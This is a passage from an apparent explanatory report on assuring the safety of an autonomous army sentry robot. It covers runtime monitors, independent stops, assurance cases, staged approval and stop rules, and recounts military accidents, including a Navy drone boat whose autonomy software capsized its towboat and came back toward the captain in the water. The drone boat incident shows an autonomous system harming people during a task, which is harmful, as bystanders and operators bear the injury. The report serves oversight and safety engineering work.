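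An accident off Southern California in November 2013 shows how supervision can fail even when several people can intervene. A drone flew into the warship USS Chancellorsville and went through its hull, slightly injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. According to Claims Journal (2014), a Navy report blamed a malfunctioning control system and human error. The report recommended action against the captain and three of the crew for not doing enough to stop the drone, and found that the control tower ashore had also reacted slowly.

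The depot's guard should still carry a stop button. But nobody has a good estimate of how often a guard in the third month of quiet patrols would press it in time, so the army assumes no help from the guard in its calculation.

### How a monitor takes over

Engineers can automate part of the supervisor's job so that it doesn't depend on a person staying alert. The Department of Defense calls the method runtime assurance and describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. The wrapper monitors the system and can intervene to bring it to a safe condition. "Deterministic" means that the same readings always produce the same response. The wrapper can also be small, because it only has to detect that the robot has broken a limit, not work out where an intruder is heading. Engineers can therefore check it far more thoroughly than the autonomous software.

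The sentry's independent stop is a very basic example. A pressure-sensitive bumper alone wouldn't be enough, because at walking pace the robot would travel about half a metre after touching someone and could push them into a parked truck. So the engineers add a laser scanner at shin height, like those on driverless factory carts. The scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front and halts the robot for a person or a pallet, so it doesn't need to recognise people. It can also detect the crouching worker whom the camera misses.

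Suppose a software fault now sends the robot towards that worker.

1. The scanner measures the distance ahead 25 times a second. The main software doesn't use this scanner and can't switch it off.
2. A simple circuit compares each measurement with a fixed threshold of 2 metres.
3. When the worker is closer than that, the circuit disconnects the motors and applies the brakes, acting directly on the wiring.
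4. The robot stays where it is until the guard resets it with a key. If it has pinned someone, the guard can release the brakes with a lever and roll it back.
5. A recorder saves the last minute of data, and the engineers treat the event as a hazardous fault even though nobody was hurt.

The threshold has to be well above the average stopping distance because stopping distances vary. If their standard deviation is 30 centimetres, a 2-metre threshold would be too short only about 3 times in 100,000.

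A larger threshold would be safer still, but the robot would then halt at every pallet near its route. Guards who have to walk over and reset it twenty times a night will eventually tape over the scanner. The army can prevent some of these halts by clearing a wide lane. It should do that anyway, because no brake could stop the robot in time if a worker stepped out from behind a truck half a metre in front of it.

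The guidebook adds that a wrapper can work with any software that meets its interface requirements. This is a big advantage for a system still in development, because a weekly update can invalidate most of the patrol record. The evidence about the stop remains valid as long as the update doesn't affect the robot's speed, weight or brakes.

The method's drawbacks include extra complexity, extra computing and a monitor that itself needs testing. According to the guidebook, defining the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior is a significant challenge when the boundary depends on many quantities at once. The sentry is an easy case because standing still is nearly always safe for it. But a drone that cuts its motors falls on whatever is below, and a truck that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash.

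The guidebook also suggests that machine learning could help a monitor detect anomalies. A learned detector may be useful for warning a guard that the robot is behaving oddly, but it should not have sole control of the brakes, because it could have the same kind of hidden weakness as the software it monitors.

### Multiplying the safeguards

With the stop fitted, three things have to go wrong on the same patrol before the robot seriously injures someone. The software has to have a hazardous fault, the stop has to fail, and a person has to be in the path. If the chances are at most 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 100, then the chance of an injury is at most

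1/100 × 1/1,000 × 2/100 = 2/10,000,000

which is the tolerable rate.

The figure for faults comes from the 300 clean patrols, and the figure for people comes from the cameras. Under the 3/n bound, the engineers need about 3,000 clean trials of the stop. In each trial, they override the main software, drive the robot at a dummy and check that it halts in time. At one trial a minute, this takes 50 hours. If the robot fails to halt in time once, they need about 4,700 trials. The army therefore needs 300 patrols, a week or two of braking trials and some camera footage, instead of 15 million patrols.

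Multiplying bounds also combines their uncertainty. Each test's 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 10%. The army can therefore be at least 90% confident that both bounds hold, whether or not the tests are independent.

If the cameras record every patrol, the camera figure doesn't lower the overall confidence further, because it is a full count, not an estimate from a sample. An army that wants 95% confidence overall can use a 97.5% bound for each test. It would need about 370 clean patrols and 3,700 clean stops, which is not much extra work.

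### One cause, two failures

For the multiplication to be valid, the army needs the chance that the stop fails on a patrol when the software has just had a fault. The 3,000 trials measured how often the stop fails on a robot with no other faults, which can be a very different number.

Suppose the stop needs electricity to apply the brakes and draws it from the robot's main battery. A loose cable cuts the power while the robot is on the slope by the loading bay. The computer and steering shut down, and the 500 kg robot starts to roll downhill. The stop can't apply the brakes because the loose cable has cut its power too.

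If a shared cause of this kind disables the stop in 5% of faults, the stop fails in those cases and in 1 in 1,000 of the others, or about 5.1% altogether. The chance of a serious injury becomes

1/100 × 5.1/100 × 2/100 ≈ 1/100,000

per patrol. Over 500 patrols, that is about 1 in 200 a year, fifty times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Yet the robot could have passed exactly the same tests.

| Share of faults in which the same cause disables the stop | Yearly chance of a serious injury |
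|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 900 |
| 5% | 1 in 200 |
| All (the same as having no stop) | 1 in 10 |

If even 1 fault in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the stop, the risk doubles, because the original calculation had already used up the whole allowance. Testing is unlikely to reveal something so rare. The robot's early versions had a total of 14 hazardous faults on the range. Even if the engineers had already fitted the stop and it had worked all 14 times, up to about 1 in 5 faults could still disable it.

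The army therefore has to rely mainly on design. It can fit brakes that are applied by springs and held off by electricity, so that a power failure stops the robot. Lifts and heavy lorries have brakes that work in much the same way. The engineers can then cut the power a few hundred times, including on the slope, to check that the springs are strong enough.

The cable is only one thing the software and the stop might have in common. Rain can get into both, a hurried mechanic can reassemble both badly after the same service, and a radio command meant for one can reach the other. Engineers can list these shared causes and separate what they can, but they will never be sure the list is complete, so it would be wise to leave some safety margin elsewhere. Locking the gates during patrols might reduce the chance of a person in the path from 2 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. With the 5% shared cause, the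 yearly risk would then be about 1 in 4,000, which is much lower but still above the ceiling.

Faults can also be more likely when people are nearby. Suppose somebody is within reach 2% of the time overall but 20% of the time at dusk, when the day shift goes home. If the low sun also causes half of the robot's faults, the chance that someone is in the path during a fault is about 11%, and the risk is more than five times what the army calculated using the 2% figure. The army could avoid this by not patrolling at dusk.

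### Two accidents with the Phalanx

Armed forces have killed and injured people in exercises and trials where everyone assumed a limit would protect them. In most of the accidents described here, officials blamed people or broken parts, and only one may have come mainly from a machine's decision to fire. This is weak evidence that autonomy is safe, since few of the machines in past exercises had much autonomy. The accidents are better evidence about limits, which older equipment needs just as much.

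In October 1989, USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were on a routine gunnery exercise in the Atlantic, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from El Paso's Phalanx gun hit Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

According to a popular account, for which an official source is hard to find, the gun hit its target drone and then fired again at the falling wreck, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire. If this is right, the gun worked as designed, and autonomy was a large part of the problem, because the gun treated the falling drone as a continuing threat and nobody decided to shoot in that direction. The planners must have assumed that a gun aimed at a drone would hit nothing else. They had no effective limit on the directions in which it could fire, and such a limit would have had to change constantly as both ships moved.

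The Phalanx was involved in another accident in June 1996, during an international exercise in the Pacific. An American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri, and the ship's Phalanx shot down the plane instead of the target. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri's crew picked them up. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to the face, and the other man had only grazes.

Early reports pointed to a mechanical fault. Japanese defence officials said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not hit the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, a Japanese investigation blamed the crew. It found that the gunnery officer ordered the ship to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's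 *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

The distance between the plane and its target was also a limit, but officials disagreed about its length. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the plane, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. At the plane's speed of 340 knots, a target 2.5 miles back would follow about 23 seconds behind it. An officer could use that gap if someone had confirmed where the plane was. With a 100-metre cable, the gap would be just over half a second, and the exercise would have been reckless however careful the officer was.

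It seems fair to blame human error for the order to fire, but that doesn't fully explain the accident. The Phalanx can fire two seconds after it detects a target, so an officer who gives the order too early has almost no time to take it back. If programming was supposed to protect the plane, it should have worked even when the officer made a mistake. The programmed limit may have depended on someone entering or confirming the plane's position. If so, one omission would have defeated both safeguards, and the army could draw the same lesson for its sentry calculation as it could from the loose cable.

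### The gun at Lohatla

The worst of these accidents happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, a South African army training centre. It involved a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun. The soldiers weren't using the gun's computerised mode that day, although people sometimes describe the accident as a robot gun going out of control.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement, describes eight guns in a row, 20 metres apart, facing ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The guns have an electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries that the crew sets in advance, but the battery was using the manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung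 all the way to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

Those in charge assumed that a clamped gun would keep pointing at its target, so placing the crews in line with one another seemed acceptable. An experienced safety officer was on the range, but no supervisor could have reacted in time to the burst, which Lekota put at 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

They also had evidence that looked good. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise with eight guns, and each had fired between 500 and 800 rounds without an accident. That was several thousand rounds in total, but for a part that wears out slowly and breaks suddenly, the number of rounds matters less than the number of guns and their condition.

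A military board of inquiry later found that a connection between the gun's hand-operated selector lever and the gearbox that turns it had broken. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the board found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A random sample of eight of the 48 would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one gun with a sheared pin. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended that the guns be redesigned and go through a new operational test before the army accepted them again.

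*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both found that software was not to blame. They also ruled out human negligence, which is more debatable. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht interviewed, said the available information suggested that the gun's end-stops were missing. End-stops are blocks that physically prevent a gun from turning beyond a set arc, and Young said they would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, similarly said in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* that, besides the pin that broke, the gun had fixed safety pins to restrict its firing area.

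Young was not part of the inquiry and may have been wrong about this gun. Still, the situation called for an independent limit such as an end-stop, because a steel block works whether the gun swings because of software, a broken pin or a careless gunner. The crews could also have put a thick bank of earth between each gun and the next, so that a gun that swung to the left would have fired into the bank.

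The gun swung just after the technicians finished their repair. Officials didn't blame them in their findings, but a repaired machine is not quite the machine that passed the earlier tests. If the sentry breaks down during a patrol, the guard shouldn't let it resume until a mechanic has driven it at a dummy a few times, with everyone else out of reach, and checked that the stop still works.

### Drone boats in California

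In 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of air and sea drones quickly. On 23 June, a support boat was towing one of them out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone overtook the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

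Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a much fuller account. The crews had put the drones' engines in neutral and turned off the autonomous mode, which they planned to use only once the boats were well out to sea. A safety lock was supposed to keep it off. Then an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the lock.

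Once the autonomous software was on, it followed a rule to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. The nearest object was the boat towing the drone. The drone sped off to get clear, still attached by the rope, and swerved from side to side in front of the towboat. The captain could not take control of it. After the towboat capsized, the drone turned and came back towards the captain in the water, until the captain of another towboat steered between them.

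A simple human error, the mistaken message, started the accident. Autonomy made it much worse, because a boat does not usually pull against its tow rope just because its engine has started. The 80-metre rule was presumably there for safety, and it would have been sensible in open water. An engineer who gives a monitor a fallback action should therefore check that the action is safe everywhere the machine might be, including on a trailer or under tow.

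The lock was a weak limit because someone could release it with a message from the dock. Afterwards, the programme added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats clearly display which mode they were in. These are good changes, although the towboat captain would also have needed a way to stop the drone. The limit on live ammunition did hold. According to Manson, Replicator's managers were not yet comfortable putting it on an uncrewed vessel, so the worst the mistaken message could do was set a fast boat loose in a harbour.

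The test had not begun. The crews were only moving equipment, which is probably when people are least on their guard. The sentry's 500 patrols a year also leave out the hours when mechanics charge it, clean it and load it onto a trailer. People stand very close to it then, and the figure of 2 in 100 for a person in the path is useless during those hours. A plug that disconnects the motors when removed would help, as long as the mechanic keeps it in a pocket while working.

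In July, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. The Reuters journalist David Jeans obtained videos of the collision but quoted no explanation from the Navy or the manufacturers. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomous software from other companies. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which made some of that software. L3Harris said that it stood behind its product's safety and that the operator who sent the mistaken message in June did not work for the company.

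The organisers seem to have assumed that each boat would avoid the others, even one that had stopped unexpectedly. They could have relied less on the software by having every boat cut its engine as soon as one stalled, or by keeping the boats too far apart to meet. The failure damaged only equipment because nobody was aboard either boat.

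## Making the case and approving use in stages

The army has test results, an independent stop and a list of operating limits for its sentry robot. The officer who must decide about the first patrol can't tell from the test reports alone why those tests are enough, so the officer also needs an assurance case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

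Many industries call this a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which led to calls for operators to argue explicitly that their systems were safe.

### A short case for the sentry

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides model arguments written for Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory. A case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the person writing the case divides it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

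The templates assume a vehicle with only passive defences, such as armour, and don't cover the ethics or legality of systems that fight. The sentry meets that assumption while it carries a training laser, but the army couldn't reuse the argument after loading the gun.

The top claim for the first patrols could be: "The sentry robot, running software version 14 and carrying a training laser instead of a gun, is acceptably safe to patrol the depot fence at up to 1.5 metres per second, in dry weather and outside the dusk shift change, for the next 500 patrols." "Acceptably safe" means at most 2 serious injuries per 10 million patrols, with every reasonably practicable precaution in place. Each restriction reduces the testing needed. If the claim covers only dry weather, the army doesn't have to show that the robot can brake on wet concrete, but it has to cancel the patrol when it rains.

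| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't shoot anyone | A sergeant inspects it before each patrol | Somebody refits the gun for a demonstration |
| At most 1 patrol in 100 has a hazardous fault | 300 clean patrols on the range | The depot differs from the range |
| The independent stop fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 clean braking trials | Whatever caused the fault also disables the stop |
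| Someone is in the path at most 2% of the time | Camera footage of the route | Workers come closer once they are used to the robot |
| No armed soldier acts on a false alarm | Drills in which a guard checks the picture first | After fifty false alarms, the guard stops looking |
| All of this stays true for 500 patrols | A log of every repair and update | A mechanic installs version 15 without telling anyone |

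The argument is that the robot has no other way to cause a serious injury, and that the three rates in the table multiply to give the tolerable rate. The last row follows Bloomfield and colleagues, who ask for one argument that a system is safe at first and another that it will remain safe.

This case is short because the robot does very little. The Department of Defense warns that cases for complex autonomous systems can become intricate and take a lot of time and money to maintain.

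### Where a reviewer should attack

Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the claim is false, from an undercutting one, which is a reason to doubt it. A video of the stop failing repeatedly would rebut the claim about the stop. If the engineers had used the same upright dummy in all 3,000 trials, that would undercut the claim, because the stop might still fail for a crouching worker.

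A reviewer could start with the 300 clean patrols. If 30 were in rain, only 270 count towards a claim about dry weather, and the 95% upper bound rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 90. The team can fix this simply by running 30 more dry patrols.

The multiplication is a more serious weakness, because it leaves no margin for a shared cause like the loose cable. Instead of arguing that there are no such causes, the army could lock the gates during patrols. With someone in the path only 1 time in 1,000, the stop could fail in as many as 2 faults out of 100, for any reason:

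1/100 × 2/100 × 1/1,000 = 2/10,000,000

Engineers can test this more modest claim directly. They cause 150 different faults on the range, such as a power cut, a frozen computer or a corrupted map, and check that the stop works each time. If it always does, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2 in 100 on the chance that a fault disables the stop. This bound is rough because the engineers choose the faults and may miss ones that disable the stop. An outside team should therefore choose some of the faults.

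The claim most worth challenging is that the robot has no other way to hurt anyone, since its authors can't have tested for a hazard they forgot. The table leaves out the guard who walks behind the robot. The cameras count only workers and drivers, and the scanner faces forwards, so nothing would stop the robot if it reversed towards the guard. If 1 patrol in 100 has a fault, and 1 fault in 10 sends the robot backwards, this will happen about once every two years. The engineers could remove the switch that lets the motors run in reverse. They should also keep the guard at least five metres back, which leaves more than three seconds to step aside if the robot turns round. The table also omits the battery, which could catch fire beside the fuel drums.

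Hawkins gives a similar example, a safety case for an insulin pump. The case lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards, but experience with earlier pumps then reveals that some patients are allergic to the materials.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case isn't complete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Hawkins lists five possible responses to a doubt: show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence in the disputed evidence, set a rule for the system's operators, or monitor for the problem in use. Locking the gates is an example of a change, and the guard's five metres is an operating rule.

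The authors should also keep a record of each doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to work out what such a record should contain. A card for the guard would give the name and expertise of the person who raised the problem, the software version, why the problem matters, the remedy, the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question, such as a new gearbox. Without the card, a mechanic might assume next year that the reversing switch was missing by mistake and refit it.

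*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating a confidence score for a whole case would give trustworthy results in practice. The 90% figure in the sentry's case is only the chance that two test bounds both hold. It doesn't cover the possibility that the people who wrote the case overlooked the guard.

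### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The usual objection to assurance cases is that people write them to get a system approved, so they start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for support. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.

This contributed to the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to the inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

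That assumption had some basis, since 30 years of flying is far better evidence than 300 patrols. But the authors were supposed to look for rare dangers, and the good record gave them an excuse not to look very hard. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

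Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject the complaint that people always write them at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Chris Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research that finds it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

Hawkins replies that the problem is how people write safety cases, and points to Haddon-Cave's own conclusion that a carefully prepared case would have saved the Nimrod. Under Hawkins's method, the writers stop after each layer of the argument, list what could be wrong with it, and respond before writing the next. At that stage they still have time to change the design, which they wouldn't if the first challenge came from a reviewer at the end.

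This should help, but it relies on the authors to doubt their own work, and engineers who forgot the guard once could forget it again. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming the method, calls outside reviewers a good defence against the bias but notes that they mostly get involved late. It also describes a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false. The army could combine the two ideas by asking a team outside the programme to start a counter-case before the first range test. The team would try to show that the sentry will hurt someone, and finding the reversing fault would count as a success.

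The army should also decide beforehand which results would make it refuse permission. A reader learns nothing from a verdict of "safe" if no result would have changed it. These precautions won't remove the bias. But an officer who wants the robot to succeed will have the same bias when reading a folder of test reports, and a written argument at least gives other people specific claims to challenge.

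### Approving a vehicle like a drug

Even a sound case covers only one version, one route and 500 patrols. If the army wants more than that, it can use staged approval, granting permission one step at a time and requiring separate evidence for each.

*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) proposes approving self-driving vehicles much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Regulators normally test a vehicle against fixed standards, such as a maximum braking distance. This works when the conditions of use are clear, or when a driver judges them, as when deciding whether a road is suitable for cruise control. But an autonomous vehicle has to recognise the situation as well as respond to it, and nobody can list all the situations in advance.

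A driving test doesn't solve the problem either, because it covers only a few rules and a simple course, and examiners rely on the driver's ordinary human abilities for the rest. London and Danks think drugs are a better model, because doctors also use drugs without knowing exactly when or why they work, or everything that affects the result.

Under their proposal, the regulator approves an "ensemble", meaning the hardware, the software and the developers' account of the conditions the vehicle can handle. The same truck is part of one ensemble when it carries parcels between a few fixed points and a different one when it delivers to any address in a city. By this reasoning, moving the sentry to a second depot would require a new approval even if nobody changed the robot.

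Approval then has three phases:

1. **Early-phase testing** takes place in simulation and in controlled physical settings. Its purpose is to find where the system fails and to adjust the design or narrow the permitted conditions. For the sentry, this is the work on the range.
2. **Transitional testing** moves into the real world under close monitoring. It starts in ideal conditions and adds difficulty on purpose. London and Danks consider a claim such as "accident-free for two million miles" relatively uninformative, because it doesn't reveal which conditions the vehicle met. The sentry could start on dry nights behind locked gates.
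3. **Confirmatory testing** measures reliability in uncontrolled conditions over a longer period, at first with trained engineers who log every intervention. London and Danks compare this to the years in which doctors prescribe a new drug and report unexpected side effects.

The regulator could demand data from every phase, keep monitoring after approval and order changes.

Much of this suits the sentry, because the army can't list every situation at the depot, conditions matter as much as the machine, and some problems will appear only in use. Monitoring is harder, though, because serious injuries at the depot should be too rare to count. A drug company can count side effects in thousands of patients, but the army has to monitor hazardous faults and near misses instead.

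The comparison with drug trials is much weaker for a weapon in combat, because an enemy wants it to fail. Bacteria can become resistant to a drug, but an enemy can deliberately look for conditions the tests left out. If they learn that testers never tried the robot in smoke, they will use smoke. A fault rate from a quiet depot, however carefully the army measured it, may then be useless for predicting how often the robot will fail in combat.

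Secrecy also makes it harder for armies to learn from each other's failures. The regulator London and Danks propose would protect trade secrets but pass general safety lessons between companies. An army could give cleared inspectors the same access, but it would hesitate to tell other countries that, for example, its robot can't see people in grey coats. Before the Lohatla accident, South Africa hadn't heard that a pin had already failed on a similar gun abroad, because the manufacturer hadn't disclosed it, even though a manufacturer has far less reason for secrecy than an army at war.

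Patients in a drug trial also consent to take part, and some of them may benefit. London and Danks admit that other road users never agreed to the experiment they propose, and reply that the regulator could stop it on the public's behalf. That is a fair answer for delivery drivers at the depot, provided that someone independent can stop the patrols, but a poor one for civilians in enemy territory, who have no regulator acting for them. The drug model is therefore a good guide for an unarmed trial at home, but an army shouldn't cite it to justify treating combat as another phase of the trial.

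### Permission for one task at a time

The Department of Defense recommends task-based certification, which is similar to how human trainees qualify. A new guard might get permission to check passes, then to drive a patrol vehicle, then to carry a weapon. Testers likewise certify an autonomous system for specific tasks in limited operations, and expect to add tasks as it improves.

Traditional testing checks a system against a list of requirements, while task-based certification checks whether it can do a useful job in realistic conditions. Testers divide the job into smaller tasks and choose measures for each, such as accuracy, time and safety. The sentry might earn separate certificates for following the fence, halting when it meets someone, and reporting intruders. If it follows the fence well but reports every fox as an intruder, the army can approve it for the first task but not the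 third.

The Department of Defense admits several weaknesses in the method. Realistic scenarios and suitable measures are hard to design, testing may need expensive simulators and experts, and judging complex decisions is partly subjective. The method also assumes that the system will keep improving and gaining abilities, which may be unnecessary. The army may only ever want the sentry to follow a fence, but people running a programme with a series of certificates will probably feel pressure to seek the next one.

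The comparison with trainees also has a weakness. Short tests work for people because someone who can drive safely in one yard can usually do so in another, but a robot may lose that ability if the second yard has shinier concrete. Tasks can also interfere with one another, for example when driving and reporting share a processor. A certificate should therefore state the place and conditions as well as the task, and testers should try certified tasks together before approving the combination.

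The guidebook also lets certification standards evolve, which is sensible between versions as testers learn more. But if testers lower a standard after the sentry has failed it, they are again choosing the conclusion first.

### Deciding without acting

Other staged schemes show how an army might gather evidence in the real setting before the robot can act there. Angelidis and colleagues propose one for disaster mapping, in which an AI system is first tested on benchmark questions, some of them unanswerable. It then replays past emergencies, so that its maps can be compared with those human analysts delivered. Next it runs silently during live events, then sends its maps through normal quality control, and finally handles small jobs alone. The emergency service sets the pass mark at each stage. A system that fails moves back, and one whose performance drifts may no longer act alone.

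Unanswerable questions would be useful for testing the sentry too. In one benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues examined, the model with the best score on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while another rejected 90%. Testers could fog the sentry's camera and check that it reports an obscured view rather than a clear path.

A patrol robot has to move, so it can't be tested as harmlessly as a map that nobody sees. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) suggest a sequence for robots and laboratory machines that takes this into account. Testing starts with recorded or simulated data, moves to real hardware with harmless materials, and then to supervised trials with stop conditions fixed in advance. Testers next cause faults and make sensors disagree, and only then should they let the machine work unattended for longer or more freely. For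 the sentry, the training laser serves as the harmless material. But with a 500 kg robot, testers should cause the faults before the supervised patrols begin, because the guards at the depot depend on the stop working from the first night.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Kerianne Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) sets out a longer series of stages, written for a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office. It has nine levels of technical readiness, from an idea to a system that has completed successful missions. Unusually, it also has a separate nine-level scale for trust. At the lowest level, only the designer finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. Testers come next, then operators in a simulation and in increasingly realistic settings, and finally the whole community of operators. People are overconfident if their trust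 exceeds the system's readiness, and they may refuse to use a system that works if they trust it too little.

On this scale, a low-stakes mission could move the sentry from trust level 6, where operators accept it in a relevant environment, to level 7, where they accept it in an operational one. That is close to what Roff and Danks hoped such missions would do. But neither scale includes a rate of injury, so a high level can't replace the tolerable rate. The definitions also need revising, because level 7 describes the software as early prototypes, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. The wording matches level 3's, so it may be a copying mistake.

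Hobbs and colleagues also recommend having a system decide what it would do without letting it act. NASA did this with AEGIS, software that chooses targets for a Mars rover to study. Controllers first loaded it onto the Opportunity rover in 2009, almost six years after the rover landed. They let the software do more and more of the planning before they allowed it to carry out an observation.

For the sentry, a guard could drive the robot by remote control while its software processed the camera feed and recorded the commands it would have given. If a worker steps out and the software would have kept going, the engineers have found a hazardous fault without endangering the worker. But the software's commands don't move the robot, so the test can't show their results. Suppose the software would have turned left towards a stack of pallets, but the guard drives straight on. The camera then shows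 the guard's route, and the test doesn't reveal whether the software would have detected the pallets in time. These patrols can reveal bad single decisions, but they are less useful for finding a series of small errors that end in a crash.

### A procedure for the sentry

The army can combine these ideas in a procedure short enough for a depot to follow.

Before testing, the army fixes in writing the top claim, the tolerable rate, the number of tests for each stage, and what counts as a serious injury, a hazardous fault and a near miss. The figures in each of the two rows below multiply to 2 serious injuries per 10 million patrols.

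| Stage | Patrols with a hazardous fault | Stop fails after a fault | Someone in the path | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates locked | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 patrols and 150 deliberate faults |
| Gates open | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 3,000 patrols and 300 deliberate faults |

Approving the robot for use with the gates open requires ten times as many test patrols as with them locked, because workers and drivers will be near it much more often. The army will want to open the gates eventually, since it can't learn how drivers react to the robot with the gates locked. Ten copies of the robot, each making 20 patrols a day on the range, could finish 3,000 in 15 days, but the team should spread the patrols over several months to include different light and temperatures.

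**Write the stop rules.** A stop rule is a condition, written down in advance, that suspends or withdraws permission. For the sentry, the army could use these:

- Permission ends if the robot injures or even touches anyone, or if the independent stop fails once.
- Patrols pause after any hazardous fault until engineers can explain it. With the gates locked, a third fault in the same block of 100 patrols ends permission.
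- Patrols pause if cameras show people in the path more often than the case allows, or if the route, speed, weight or software differs from the top claim.

The limit of three faults is a compromise. A robot with an acceptable fault rate of 1 patrol in 100 will reach the limit by chance in about 8% of blocks. One that fails on 5 in 100 will reach it in about 88%. A limit of two faults would catch dangerous robots more often, but it would also end permission for the acceptable robot in about a quarter of blocks. Once the gates are open, the allowed fault rate is ten times lower, so a second fault in 100 patrols should be enough to end permission.

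An outsider whose career doesn't depend on the weapon should review the numbers and the stop rules before the first test and keep a dated copy. The same person can lead the counter-case. The army's own rules determine which official then signs the approval.

**The software first runs silently.** After the range tests, a guard drives the robot round the depot for 100 patrols while the software only records its decisions. The three-fault limit also applies here. If the software exceeds it, the depot probably differs from the range in some way the engineers missed, and they should identify the difference before the robot drives itself.

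The robot's recorder should log near misses automatically, because guards who like the robot or dislike paperwork won't report them all. A near miss could be any time the software stops the robot on its own less than three metres from a person. Near misses should be far more common than injuries, so they can give an early warning. If the robot stops an average of four metres from people in March but only three and a half in May, something has changed, perhaps the brakes or the workers' habits.

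**A breach of a stop rule should suspend the patrols.** Any guard or worker should also be able to halt them, but the programme's staff should be able to restart them only after the outside reviewer agrees that the team has found the cause. Any change to a stop rule should wait for the next approval and not apply to the breach the team is trying to explain.

**Reapproval after updates.** The count of clean patrols returns to zero after any update that affects how the robot detects people, steers or brakes. For updates to software isolated from those functions, the reviewer can accept far fewer tests. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a readiness scale for machine learning with a similarly strict rule, under which any change made in response to monitoring or user feedback moves a finished system from level 9 back to level 7. A robot with weekly updates would spend most of its time being retested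 on the range, so the developers should release changes together a few times a year. If they find a dangerous fault between releases, the patrols should stop until the repaired version has passed.

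## Who must approve the mission under current rules

A depot commander who is satisfied with the sentry robot's assurance case may still lack the authority to send it out. Which officials must approve the mission depends on the country and, in the United States, also on whether the robot counts as a weapon.

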